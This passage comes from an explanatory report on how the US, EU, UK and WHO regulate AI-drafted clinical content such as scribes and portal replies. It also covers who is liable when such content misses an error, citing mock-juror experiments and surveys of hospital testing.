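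The paper's most consequential question may be whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The paper suggests that developers could periodically repeat the benchmark tests, have clinicians review samples of real output, and watch for declining performance. Such monitoring suits a product that changes after release, but sampling is poor at finding rare errors. If the FDA accepts less evidence in advance, more patients could be exposed to these errors before anyone finds them. Lenz also notes that the FDA has suggested this kind of trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

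Many developers build their products on a model that another company trains and updates. The FDA suggests that model makers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, which a device developer could then refer to in its own application. The device developer would still have to evaluate the finished product. The FDA also asks how developers can detect and respond to updates to another company's model.

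The largest gap for AI-generated clinical content is that the FDA does not explain which functions count as devices. The law firm Covington points out this omission in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) and adds that the FDA has not said what evidence it would expect at each level of risk. Covington thinks formal policy could take several more months or years. The FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and its main guidance documents came years later.

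### Who should carry the work

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Much of the disagreement is about how to divide the checking.

Groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. They argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate the devices, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The American Hospital Association took a similar position in December 2025, when it responded to an earlier FDA consultation on AI devices in use. It asked for monitoring standards for vendors and developers, scaled to the risk of each product.

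The argument is strong for faults that affect every customer, because a developer can compare output before and after a model update, while a small practice may not even know about the update. It is weaker for local faults, such as a medication list that never reaches the system, because the hospital controls that connection. Provider groups also stand to save money and reduce their legal exposure if the duty falls on someone else, but they have some grounds for complaint. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at NYU, told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that keep working well, but that in her experience "that's not always happening".

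The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight of generative AI that protects patients and supports innovation. In June 2026 it adopted a policy on decision support, saying it will work towards standards for citing evidence and validating tools so that physicians get information they can understand and evaluate. Such standards would make the FDA's fourth criterion more meaningful, but they would not give physicians more time to read the information.

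The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, AI developers and health systems, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them, because it argues that two companies could otherwise classify similar products differently. It opposes using the axes as a new classification system and prefers tests of specific tasks to broad claims of "competency". It also wants the FDA to consider the harm from failing to send patients for care when they need it (as the clarithromycin reply did), as well as the harm from sending them unnecessarily.

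The Chamber's proposal conflicts most clearly with the provider groups' position on human review. The Chamber wants the FDA to consider whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it, which is sensible if the review works. But if the FDA lowers a product's risk rating merely because a clinician is supposed to read the output, giving clinicians more of the checking may reduce the evidence the developer needs. A fairer version would ask the developer to show how many errors reviewers catch under normal working conditions.

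In the earlier consultation, device makers' trade groups urged the FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI devices, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Patients wanted stronger reporting after release, as MedTech Dive reported, while medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting. Companies disagree about how much they need new rules. The chief executive of Aidoc, which makes imaging AI, told MedTech Dive that guidance on generative AI would be helpful but not critical.

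In October, soon after the comment period closed, US and UK regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at an industry conference in Boston, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Even if the FDA writes guidance soon, its authority may be challenged. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's power over devices that can do a doctor's work, because the states license doctors.

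### Disclosure and review rules in the US

No national policy covers the development and adoption of AI that falls outside device regulation, according to the Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026). A few narrower federal rules and a growing number of state laws fill parts of this gap.

The federal health department's technology office certifies software that holds patients' records. A rule it finalised in late 2023 requires developers of certified products to give users information about the decision support they supply. For predictive tools, which can include generative AI, the rule lists 31 items, such as the intended use, the training data and the test results. A hospital could learn from this information that a developer never tested its tool on patients like the hospital's own, but the information would not reveal a mistake in an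 individual draft. The rule requires much less information about tools that the hospital buys from another company and connects to its records software.

The requirement took effect in January 2025, but that December the same office proposed removing it in a deregulatory package called HTI-5. A hospital that needs this information would be wise to require it by contract, whatever happens to the rule.

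A separate federal rule against discrimination requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms, as the AMA explains. The rule also applies to hospitals that receive federal money. It would be relevant if a system left out more warnings for patients who write in poor English, but it does not cover errors that affect everyone equally.

State laws deal more directly with AI-written text. California's AB 3030, in effect since January 2025, applies when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. The message must carry a notice that AI generated it and explain how to reach a person. But the law waives both requirements if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message.

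This exemption makes sense if the review is thorough, because the message is then effectively the clinician's own, but the law sets no standard for thoroughness. The patient on simvastatin would receive no notice because her doctor read the draft before sending it. She would have less reason to question the reply than if it had been sent unread with a notice.

Texas SB 1188, in effect since September 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations to review the records that AI creates, following state medical board standards, and to tell patients that they use it. Another Texas law, in effect since January 2026, requires providers to disclose when they use AI in a patient's care. Illinois has a stricter law for psychotherapy. Since August 2025, it has barred AI from conducting therapy and required a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment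 plan that AI generates.

The federal government could challenge these laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so hospitals and clinicians still have to follow each law unless a court or Congress sets it aside.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act specifies the conditions for human review in more detail than US federal law does. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Article 14 requires developers ("providers" in the Act) to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system.

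Article 26 requires a hospital, as the deployer, to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor the system, report serious problems and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

Together the two articles cover most of the conditions that van de Sande and colleagues set for effective human judgement. The exception is the time a reviewer needs, which neither article mentions, although a regulator could read "support" to include it. A hospital might train its doctors well and give them full authority to reject drafts, but allow them only half a minute to review each one.

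Many documentation tools will never face these duties. Under Article 6(1), a medical AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require an outside body to assess it. Whether a tool meets this test depends on its intended purpose. A scribe that only transcribes and formats a consultation is generally not a device. If it also suggests diagnoses from the conversation, it provides information for diagnostic decisions, which normally puts it in a device class that needs outside assessment and therefore makes it high-risk. A summary tool could be high-risk or not, depending on whether its developer presents it as a basis for treatment decisions or as a way to find documents faster.

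This gives developers a reason to describe their products modestly. A scribe and a decision support tool may use the same model and make the same kinds of error, but only the decision support tool has to meet Article 14. The boundary is defensible because a wrong diagnosis usually does more harm than a badly formatted note. It works less well for omissions, since a note that leaves out an allergy can mislead the next doctor even if the tool recommended nothing.

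The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Systems on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their developers significantly change the design. The EU's medical device rules apply in the meantime. In December 2025, as part of a separate reform of those rules, the European Commission proposed removing medical devices from the products to which the high-risk duties apply directly.

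### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in the UK, also considers intended purpose. Scribes have proved difficult to classify. In April 2025, NHS England guidance distinguished plain transcription from generative summaries and said that a product that summarises consultations would probably be a medical device. In June 2025, NHS England told the health service that such products needed at least Class I status, the lowest-risk class. But Preston and colleagues wrote in 2026 that scribes typically do not count as devices in the UK. A practice therefore can't tell from the word "scribe" alone whether a product is a device, and has to ask what the developer says it is for.

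Even Class I status provides limited assurance. The manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules and registers it with the MHRA, usually without an outside body assessing the software first. A practice that sees the registration may wrongly assume that a regulator has tested the scribe.

NHS England's safety standards add checks that apply whether or not a product is classed as a medical device. DCB0129 requires the developer to identify hazards and document how it controls them. DCB0160 requires the organisation that deploys the product to do the same for its own setting, with a clinical safety officer in charge. Following DCB0160 should lead someone to ask whether the system receives outside prescriptions. NHS England also expects clinicians to check the output before it enters the record.

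Getting practices to follow the standards is difficult. A GP who signs up on a colleague's recommendation, as many in Derksen and colleagues' survey did, could easily start using a scribe before anyone has written the local safety case. In June 2025, NHS England warned that non-compliant scribes were in wide use. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

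### The World Health Organization's division of duties

The World Health Organization (WHO) cannot enforce rules on AI, but its 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, which can handle text, images and other kinds of data, assigns responsibilities more explicitly than most laws do. WHO recommends that developers design models for well-defined tasks and involve clinicians and patients from an early stage. It recommends that governments have an agency assess and approve models for health care, and require independent audits after release when a model is in large-scale use. It advises deployers to avoid using models in unsuitable settings and to tell users about known risks and errors.

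The independent audit is the main addition. In the US, EU and UK, most monitoring falls to the developer or the hospital, and both have reasons not to look too hard for problems in a product they have sold or bought. Outside auditors would have less to lose by finding problems. The audits would cost money, though, and poorer health systems already struggle to pay for their own testing.

### Duties and gaps

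| | Developer | Hospital or practice | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Obtain any FDA authorisation a device needs; disclose details of decision support in certified records software (repeal proposed) | Make reasonable efforts to prevent discrimination; notify patients where state law requires it | No general federal duty to review; some states require review, including Texas for AI-created records |
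| European Union | Follow device rules now; design high-risk medical devices for human oversight from August 2028 | Assign capable reviewers, monitor the system and keep logs from August 2028 | Carry out the oversight that the hospital assigns |
| United Kingdom | Register devices with the MHRA; document hazards under NHS standards in England | Prepare a local safety case under NHS standards in England | Check output before it enters the record |
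| WHO (advice only) | Design for defined tasks with clinicians and patients | Avoid unsuitable settings and explain known risks | Take part in design and evaluation |

None of these regulators reads individual drafts or routinely measures how many errors clinicians catch. US hospitals can follow voluntary guidance from their accreditation bodies, and courts can apply product liability law after a patient is harmed, but neither is a regulator's check before use.

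General chatbots are the widest gap in regulation. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's oversight. The intended-purpose test has a similar effect in Europe and the UK when a developer does not offer its chatbot for medical use. The AI Act places some duties on companies that build general-purpose models, but these duties do not include showing that the answers are safe for a particular patient. If a doctor pastes a patient's message into a chatbot on her phone and copies the answer into the portal, privacy law may apply to the data she shared. But no developer has tested the chatbot for that use, the hospital has not validated it, and nobody will monitor the result unless she tells someone she used it.

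## Who is liable when an error gets through

A patient harmed by AI-generated clinical content can claim compensation from the clinician for malpractice, from the hospital or practice for negligence, or from the developer for a defective product. The details vary by country and US state, but the main elements of each claim are similar across most of the US.

### Suing the doctor, the hospital or the developer

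In a malpractice claim, the patient must prove four things, each as more likely than not: the clinician owed her a duty of care, the care fell below the standard of a competent colleague in the same specialty, this caused her injury, and the law allows compensation for that injury. Suppose the patient whose AI-drafted reply omitted the interaction between clarithromycin and simvastatin suffers kidney failure. Her doctor clearly owed her a duty. An expert witness would probably testify that a competent doctor who answers a question about clarithromycin checks whether the patient takes a statin. Blaming the AI system that wrote the draft would be a weak defence, because the doctor approved and sent it.

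Causation is harder to prove. The patient has to show that she would have stopped the statin if the reply had told her to, and that the drugs, not the infection, damaged her kidneys. The doctor's lawyers would blame the urgent-care clinic that prescribed the antibiotic and the pharmacist who dispensed it. Even so, this is probably the easiest of the three claims, because courts are familiar with this kind of claim and the doctor's name is on the message. If the practice's software logged that the doctor had the draft open for four seconds, the patient's lawyer can use that as evidence too.

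A hospital is normally liable for the negligence of doctors it employs. Many US hospital doctors are independent contractors, and to hold the hospital liable for their negligence, the patient generally has to show that it presented the doctor as its own. She can also claim that the hospital itself was negligent, arguing that a reasonable hospital would have tested the product, discovered that it receives no prescriptions from outside clinics, and given doctors more than half a minute for each reply.

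That argument fits the facts well, but hospitals have no settled custom for testing such tools, so expert witnesses could disagree about what a reasonable hospital does. Judges may also hesitate to create a duty to investigate. In a case about jaw implants, a New Mexico appeals court worried that such a duty would merely have hospitals duplicate the FDA's work. That concern applies less to drafting tools, which the FDA has not reviewed.

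In a product liability claim, the patient must show that the product was defective when the developer supplied it and that the defect injured her. In principle, she does not have to prove that the developer was careless. She could allege a design defect because the system drafts advice about medicines without checking for interactions. Many states would require her to identify a feasible safer design, and she could point to the interaction checkers that pharmacies have used for decades. She could also allege a failure to warn if the developer never told the practice which records the system cannot access.

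The developer would probably argue that its software is not legally a product. According to Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023), most US decisions support this view, but the question is far from settled after *Lowe v. Cerner*, a 2022 federal appeals decision about an electronic records system. The developer would also argue that the doctor's decision to send the reply caused the harm. Clinician review can therefore protect the developer in court even when it fails to prevent harm to the patient. Full premarket approval by the FDA blocks many state-law safety claims against makers of the riskiest devices, but developers of drafting tools lack this defence.

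### The cases so far

In September 2026, Healthcare Dive found no public malpractice case tied to an AI scribe. Bill Satterwhite, a doctor and lawyer, told the publication that this "doesn't mean there are zero". Malpractice suits take years, and most end in settlements outside the public record (Penn State Health News, *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 2026). A signed note also may not show which sentences the AI wrote, so a patient who finds a mistake may assume that the doctor made it.

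One pending case includes an alleged fabrication. In November 2025, Jose Saucedo filed a proposed class action against Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, accusing it of recording consultations without consent (*Sharp HealthCare Sued Over AI Scribe, Patient Consent*). According to *AI Is Listening in Your Doctor's Office* (2026), his AI-generated note stated that he had consented to the recording, which he says is false. His claims concern privacy, not medical harm. But Sharp told him that the recording could stay on the vendor's servers for about 30 days before deletion, so a lawyer who takes on a malpractice case a year after a visit may find that the best evidence of what the patient said is gone.

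Other suits over scribes also concern the recordings. Patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in April 2026, according to Ars Technica's *Californians sue over AI tool that records doctor visits* (2026). Dayton Children's Hospital faces a class action for allegedly letting its vendor use recordings to improve the vendor's products, according to *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026). Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* describes a patient who took legal action to obtain the AI-enabled recording of a telehealth visit.

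A lawsuit filed in July 2026 concerns the content of AI-written medical advice that no clinician reviewed. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that he accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. The company says its chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals. OpenAI cannot blame a doctor for approving the advice, so the case could test a developer's liability more directly than a dispute about an AI scribe would.

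The most useful decided case is older and involves simpler software. In 2015 a 29-year-old Alabama man, whose father had died of a congenital heart defect, had screening tests at a clinic. The clinic sent the measurements to the software's developer, HeartWise, and the software generated a report that put his heart ultrasound in the normal range. He died weeks later of a congenital heart condition. Bettelheim (2026) writes in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the developer escaped liability because its licence left medical decisions to doctors.

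The Alabama Supreme Court's 2023 opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (Justia) is less favourable to developers than that account suggests. The court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise partly because the man's widow had alleged that somebody misinterpreted the results, which was not HeartWise's job. She never alleged that the program was badly designed, but a future patient could. The court also revived her fraud claim over HeartWise's advertising and, on procedural grounds, her negligence claim against the clinic and its doctors.

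### How contracts move the risk

Hospitals and developers can agree in advance who will pay for a harmful error. Their contracts are usually confidential, so most of the public evidence comes from lawyers who advise one side or the other. This evidence shows which terms the parties dispute, but not how often each side gets the terms it wants.

Developers usually try to disclaim liability. Foley & Lardner, a law firm, says AI vendors present themselves as only a tool for providers and disclaim responsibility for downstream use. Medical Economics (2026) calls broad disclaimers standard. Hospitals ask for indemnities, which are promises to cover the other party's losses, and Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026) advises them to seek strong ones because AI output can lead to clinical errors. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* reports a move towards indemnities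 that vary by use, with higher liability caps for clinical decision support than for administrative tools. A product that drafts replies to patients might get the lower cap if its developer sells it as administrative software, even though a missing drug warning can do as much damage there as in clinical decision support.

A contract's liability cap can matter more than its indemnity. Suppose a practice pays $60,000 a year for an AI drafting tool, and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If a court awards a patient $1.5 million, the developer pays at most $60,000 under the contract, and the practice and its insurer must pay the rest.

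A clause that requires clinician review shifts risk to the practice less visibly. If the practice promises that a clinician will check every output, the developer can argue that a four-second glance broke the contract and voided the indemnity. The practice might do better to ask for a clause stating how much reading time the developer assumed in its safety claims. It could then check before signing whether its doctors have that much time.

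The patient has not signed the contract, so it does not by itself prevent her from suing the developer. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, note that a contract cannot erase duties the law imposes. Some developers accept more risk than they have to. Digital Diagnostics, which makes an AI system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance for the system and assumes liability for injuries it causes. A developer can do this more easily for a narrow diagnostic test with a measured error rate than for a tool that writes about any medical subject.

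### Holding a developer to its own figures

A government can also act against a developer's misleading claims even if no patient has been injured. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. Paxton's office alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have deceived the hospitals.

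Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any accuracy figures it advertises, and to tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products. The case rested on consumer protection law, so the state did not have to identify an injured patient or show that a doctor had missed an error.

The advertised figure would have been very hard to verify, since testers would need to check about 300,000 summaries without finding any severe errors to be 95% confident in it. Hallucination rates also normally count fabrications, not omissions, so a product could meet the figure while leaving out important diagnoses.

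The best-known enforcement since then has concerned other kinds of AI product. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. That August, Paxton opened an investigation into whether Meta and Character.AI had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools. The Pieces settlement is still a useful precedent for hospitals, which can ask a developer for the definition and test data behind any error rate it quotes. But a developer can avoid a similar case by publishing no figures, unless a customer or regulator insists on them.

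### The EU's new rules on defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive removes some obstacles that patients face in the US. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the developer liable for defects without proof of fault. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, although a substantial software update after that date can bring them under the new directive.

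The patient still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but a court can make this easier. It can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. In the simvastatin case, the patient could ask for the records that the system received and the instructions it ran on, without first explaining how a language model works.

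Even when a clinician has approved the text, the developer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient, or reduce that liability merely because someone else, such as a careless doctor, contributed to the harm. It could still argue that the software was safe enough for its intended use, which included a doctor's review. Whether a missing warning makes a drafting tool defective will therefore depend on what safety the public is entitled to expect, which courts have yet to decide.

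Developers may also argue that bad advice is not a defective product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not liable under the old directive for a health column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive also excludes information itself. But it covers software, and the patient would be suing over the software that produced the advice, so the newspaper case is probably a poor guide.

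The directive leaves malpractice law in place. Santangelo and colleagues explain that national law still governs professional fault and causation. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and a patient generally cannot rely on it directly against a private company until their country has done so. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025.

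### How mock jurors assign blame

Because there are so few real verdicts, researchers have used experiments to study how AI affects blame. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked US adults to act as jurors in a suit against a radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. One group of 652 people read about a missed brain bleed, and another of 682 read about a missed cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

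| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In a study described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), participants judged a radiologist more harshly when AI had found what the radiologist missed. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty". Telling participants about false alerts offset the penalty in the brain bleed case but made much less difference in the cancer case.

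The simvastatin reply is closer to the second row of the table, because the AI and the doctor missed the same thing. In that version, the AI's failure did not clearly help or harm the radiologist, so a doctor should not expect much sympathy because the software missed the problem too. The 1% error rate did help, perhaps because people inferred that an abnormality missed by such an accurate system must have been hard to see. Doctors therefore have a legal as well as a clinical reason to want developers to publish error rates.

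The researchers then tested whether it matters if a radiologist also reads the scan before seeing the AI's alert. In both versions, AI flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist still missed it. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) says the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse. Of 282 participants, nearly 75% faulted a radiologist who read the scan only after the alert, but 53% faulted one who had also read it beforehand, Penn State Health News reports. A doctor answering messages could similarly list what a reply must contain before opening the AI draft, but this would use up much of the time the draft saves.

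In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) analyzed responses from 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on appointed medical experts. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then rated how reasonable the physician's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

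US participants gave an average rating of 5.45 to a physician who accepted standard advice and 4.74 to one who rejected it. For nonstandard advice, the averages were 5.16 and 5.03, which the researchers classed as equivalent. All three groups followed roughly this pattern, though the German physicians were more lenient overall. The researchers conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI advice. That is plausible for the advice they tested, but their equivalence test could rule out only differences of medium size or larger. The study also provides little evidence about drafts that depart from standard care by leaving something out, because the doctor does not know there is a choice to make.

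Real verdicts could differ a good deal from these judgements. Mock jurors get fewer details than real ones, as 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* notes, and they don't see experts cross-examined. Tacconelli and colleagues told participants that the physician's decision had caused the harm, which real defendants often dispute. The percentages also describe individuals, not juries. If 75% of individuals favour the patient, a jury of 12 will contain nine such people on average, and where the verdict must be unanimous, they have to persuade the others. In US state courts in 2005, patients won only about 23% of malpractice trials, according to the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what raises or lowers blame than of how often a doctor would lose.

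### Should liability follow the ability to prevent harm?

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. Bettelheim reports that the association also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance, and hospitals and other organisations to be responsible when they require the use of a product that causes harm. The proposal responds to the concern that clinicians end up bearing the liability for systems they do not control. Price similarly argues that giving physicians the final responsibility poorly reflects how modern medicine works.

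Legal economists argue more generally that the party able to prevent a harm most cheaply should pay for it. Suppose a health system sends 120,000 AI-drafted replies a year. Checking each one for an extra minute would take its doctors 2,000 hours, which would cost $300,000 at $150 an hour. A developer might build an automatic interaction check for $500,000 and spread the cost over 50 similar customers, at $10,000 each. If both measures prevent the same errors, the developer can do it for a thirtieth of the cost. Making the doctors pay for those errors would give the developer little reason to build the check.

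But the developer is not always the one who can prevent an error at the lowest cost. The interaction check will fail if the hospital never connects the medication list. If the patient mentioned the clarithromycin only in a phone call, the doctor who took the call may be the only person able to prevent the error. A court would have to work out years later what each party could have done, perhaps after the developer has replaced the model. Developers who face heavy liability might also fill every draft with warnings, which would make the important one easier to miss.

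Existing law can deal with some of this, because juries in many US states divide fault by percentage. A jury could hold the developer, the practice and the doctor each partly responsible for the simvastatin reply. That works only if the patient can bring a claim against the developer, which is the hardest of the three to make in the US. A law that shielded doctors without making developers easier to sue could leave her with less compensation or none.

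The words "as intended" would also cause arguments. In June the AMA called for "meaningful physician oversight" whenever AI is used in patient care, and developers usually intend a clinician to review their drafts. A doctor who sent the reply after four seconds might not qualify for the shield. One who read every line and still missed the interaction would have a much better case, even though the patient would have received the same message.

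## What surveys show about checking by hospitals

Most of the evidence on how often US hospitals test AI products on their own patients comes from the American Hospital Association's technology survey. The association sends the survey to hospital chief executives and asks them to have the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology fill it in.

### How many hospitals test their models

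In a 2025 paper in *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to the 2023 survey. According to the University of Minnesota, about 65% of hospitals used predictive models, which estimate the chance of events such as sepsis or a missed appointment. The researchers found that 61% tested their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning that a model works less well for some groups of patients. Healthcare Dive reports that these tests used the health system's own data.

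Federal analysts then compared the 2023 answers with those from 2024, when 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives these figures for hospitals with such models.

| What the hospital evaluated | At least a few models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Respondent did not know, 2024 |
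|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 63% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 44% | 57% | 21% |
| Performance after deployment | 79% | Not asked | 58% | 18% |

A hospital that tested one of its ten models counts towards the 82%. Nong's figures are close to the stricter ones for the same year, so the increase from her 61% to the later 82% mostly reflects a change of definition. On the stricter measure, testing for accuracy rose by eight percentage points in a year.

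Hospitals with less money and fewer staff test less. Nong found more local testing at hospitals with high operating margins and at those in a health system, and she warned of a "growing digital divide". Chang and colleagues report that in 2024, 76% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems had evaluated their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. The figures were 62% and 31% for bias, and 62% and 38% for monitoring after deployment. These breakdowns appear to count hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models. The gap in accuracy testing grew from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2024. Independent hospitals were also much less likely to use predictive AI (37% compared with 86%), so fewer of their patients were exposed to untested models than one would expect from the testing gap alone.

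The gap may also be smaller for tests on a hospital's own data. Respondents could count any test that used data from "your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital could answer yes because its parent company had run a test at a large, distant city hospital. For-profit hospitals reported testing for accuracy and for bias at the same rate in each year, 85% and then 83%. That would make sense if a few large chains had answered centrally for all their hospitals.

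### Predictive models and generated text

All these answers concern "machine learning or other predictive models", so a hospital could truthfully report that it evaluates every predictive model it owns without having tested its AI scribe. AI-generated clinical content is also harder to test. A hospital can compare a sepsis prediction with what happened to the patient, but it has no such outcome for checking whether a draft reply left out a warning.

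Generative AI has become more common than predictive AI at US hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed data from 2,203 hospitals in the 2025 survey and found that 77% used generative AI. Ambient scribes were used at 73% of hospitals, AI-drafted portal messages at 42% and AI-written discharge summaries at 34%. Use of generative AI built into the records system almost doubled in a year, from 31.5% of hospitals in 2024 to 61% in 2025.

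Where hospitals get these tools may affect how much they test them. Hospitals that built their own predictive models were more likely to test them than hospitals that got them from their records vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Of the hospitals that draft portal messages with AI, 77% got the tool solely from their records vendor. If hospitals trust the vendor's drafts as readily as they seem to trust its predictions, replies like the one about clarithromycin are among the least likely to be tested locally.

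*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) comes closest to linking the two kinds of AI. It compares generative AI use with the evaluation of predictive models at the 2,174 hospitals that answered the AI questions in 2024. Among hospitals with predictive models, 46.7% tested most or all of them for accuracy and bias and also monitored them after deployment. Another 32.6% did none of these things consistently, yet 28.2% of that group already used generative AI. By these figures, about 23% of the hospitals that used both kinds of AI did not consistently check their predictive models, which are easier to check than generative AI.

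Of the hospitals that did all three kinds of evaluation, 40.2% already used generative AI, compared with 61.1% of those that did only one kind. Another 40.2% of the hospitals that did all three planned to use it within a year. The difference in current use may be because careful testing takes time, but the survey can't show this.

A newer survey covers AI products more broadly, but only at 27 health systems. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, reports that 92% of them test AI before deployment, while 44% have a separate data environment for testing. Seventeen respondents complained of relying on manual spreadsheets. Only one health system (4%) described its AI strategy as advanced.

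### How far to trust the answers

Nobody checked these answers against hospital records. "Evaluated for accuracy" could mean a pharmacist and a nurse reviewing 30 charts in an afternoon, or a six-month trial in which the model ran silently alongside normal care. Respondents did not have to report how many errors they found or whether they rejected a product as a result. In 2024, 51% of hospitals replied, down from 58% the year before. The analysts weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, location and similar traits, but they could not correct for hospitals that were proud of their AI programmes possibly being more willing to reply.

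The surveys are better evidence of differences between hospitals than of how much testing hospitals do. If most hospitals overstate their testing by about the same amount, the 35-point gap between system members and independent hospitals is still informative. The "don't know" answers are also informative, and perhaps the most candid in the survey. At roughly one hospital in six, the person chosen to respond because they knew the most about its technology could not say whether anyone had tested its models for accuracy.

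### The Joint Commission's guidance and certification

US hospitals had no common description of good practice until September 2025. The Joint Commission is a private body that accredits hospitals, many of which use its accreditation to qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. In June 2025 the Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians, to develop guidance, playbooks and a certification programme.

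The guidance came out that September. According to *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, it covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, the reporting of safety events, and the assessment of risk and bias. It also calls for local validation and monitoring in use. But CHAI says these recommendations are "to be flexibly interpreted" by each organisation, which leaves a small clinic free to do very little.

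CHAI's playbooks followed in 2026, after workshops and consultation with more than 100 healthcare organisations. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the playbooks set out baseline controls under eight headings, including an AI policy, risk assessments, supplier management and staff training. A week later the Joint Commission launched its certification, which covers five areas: governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training.

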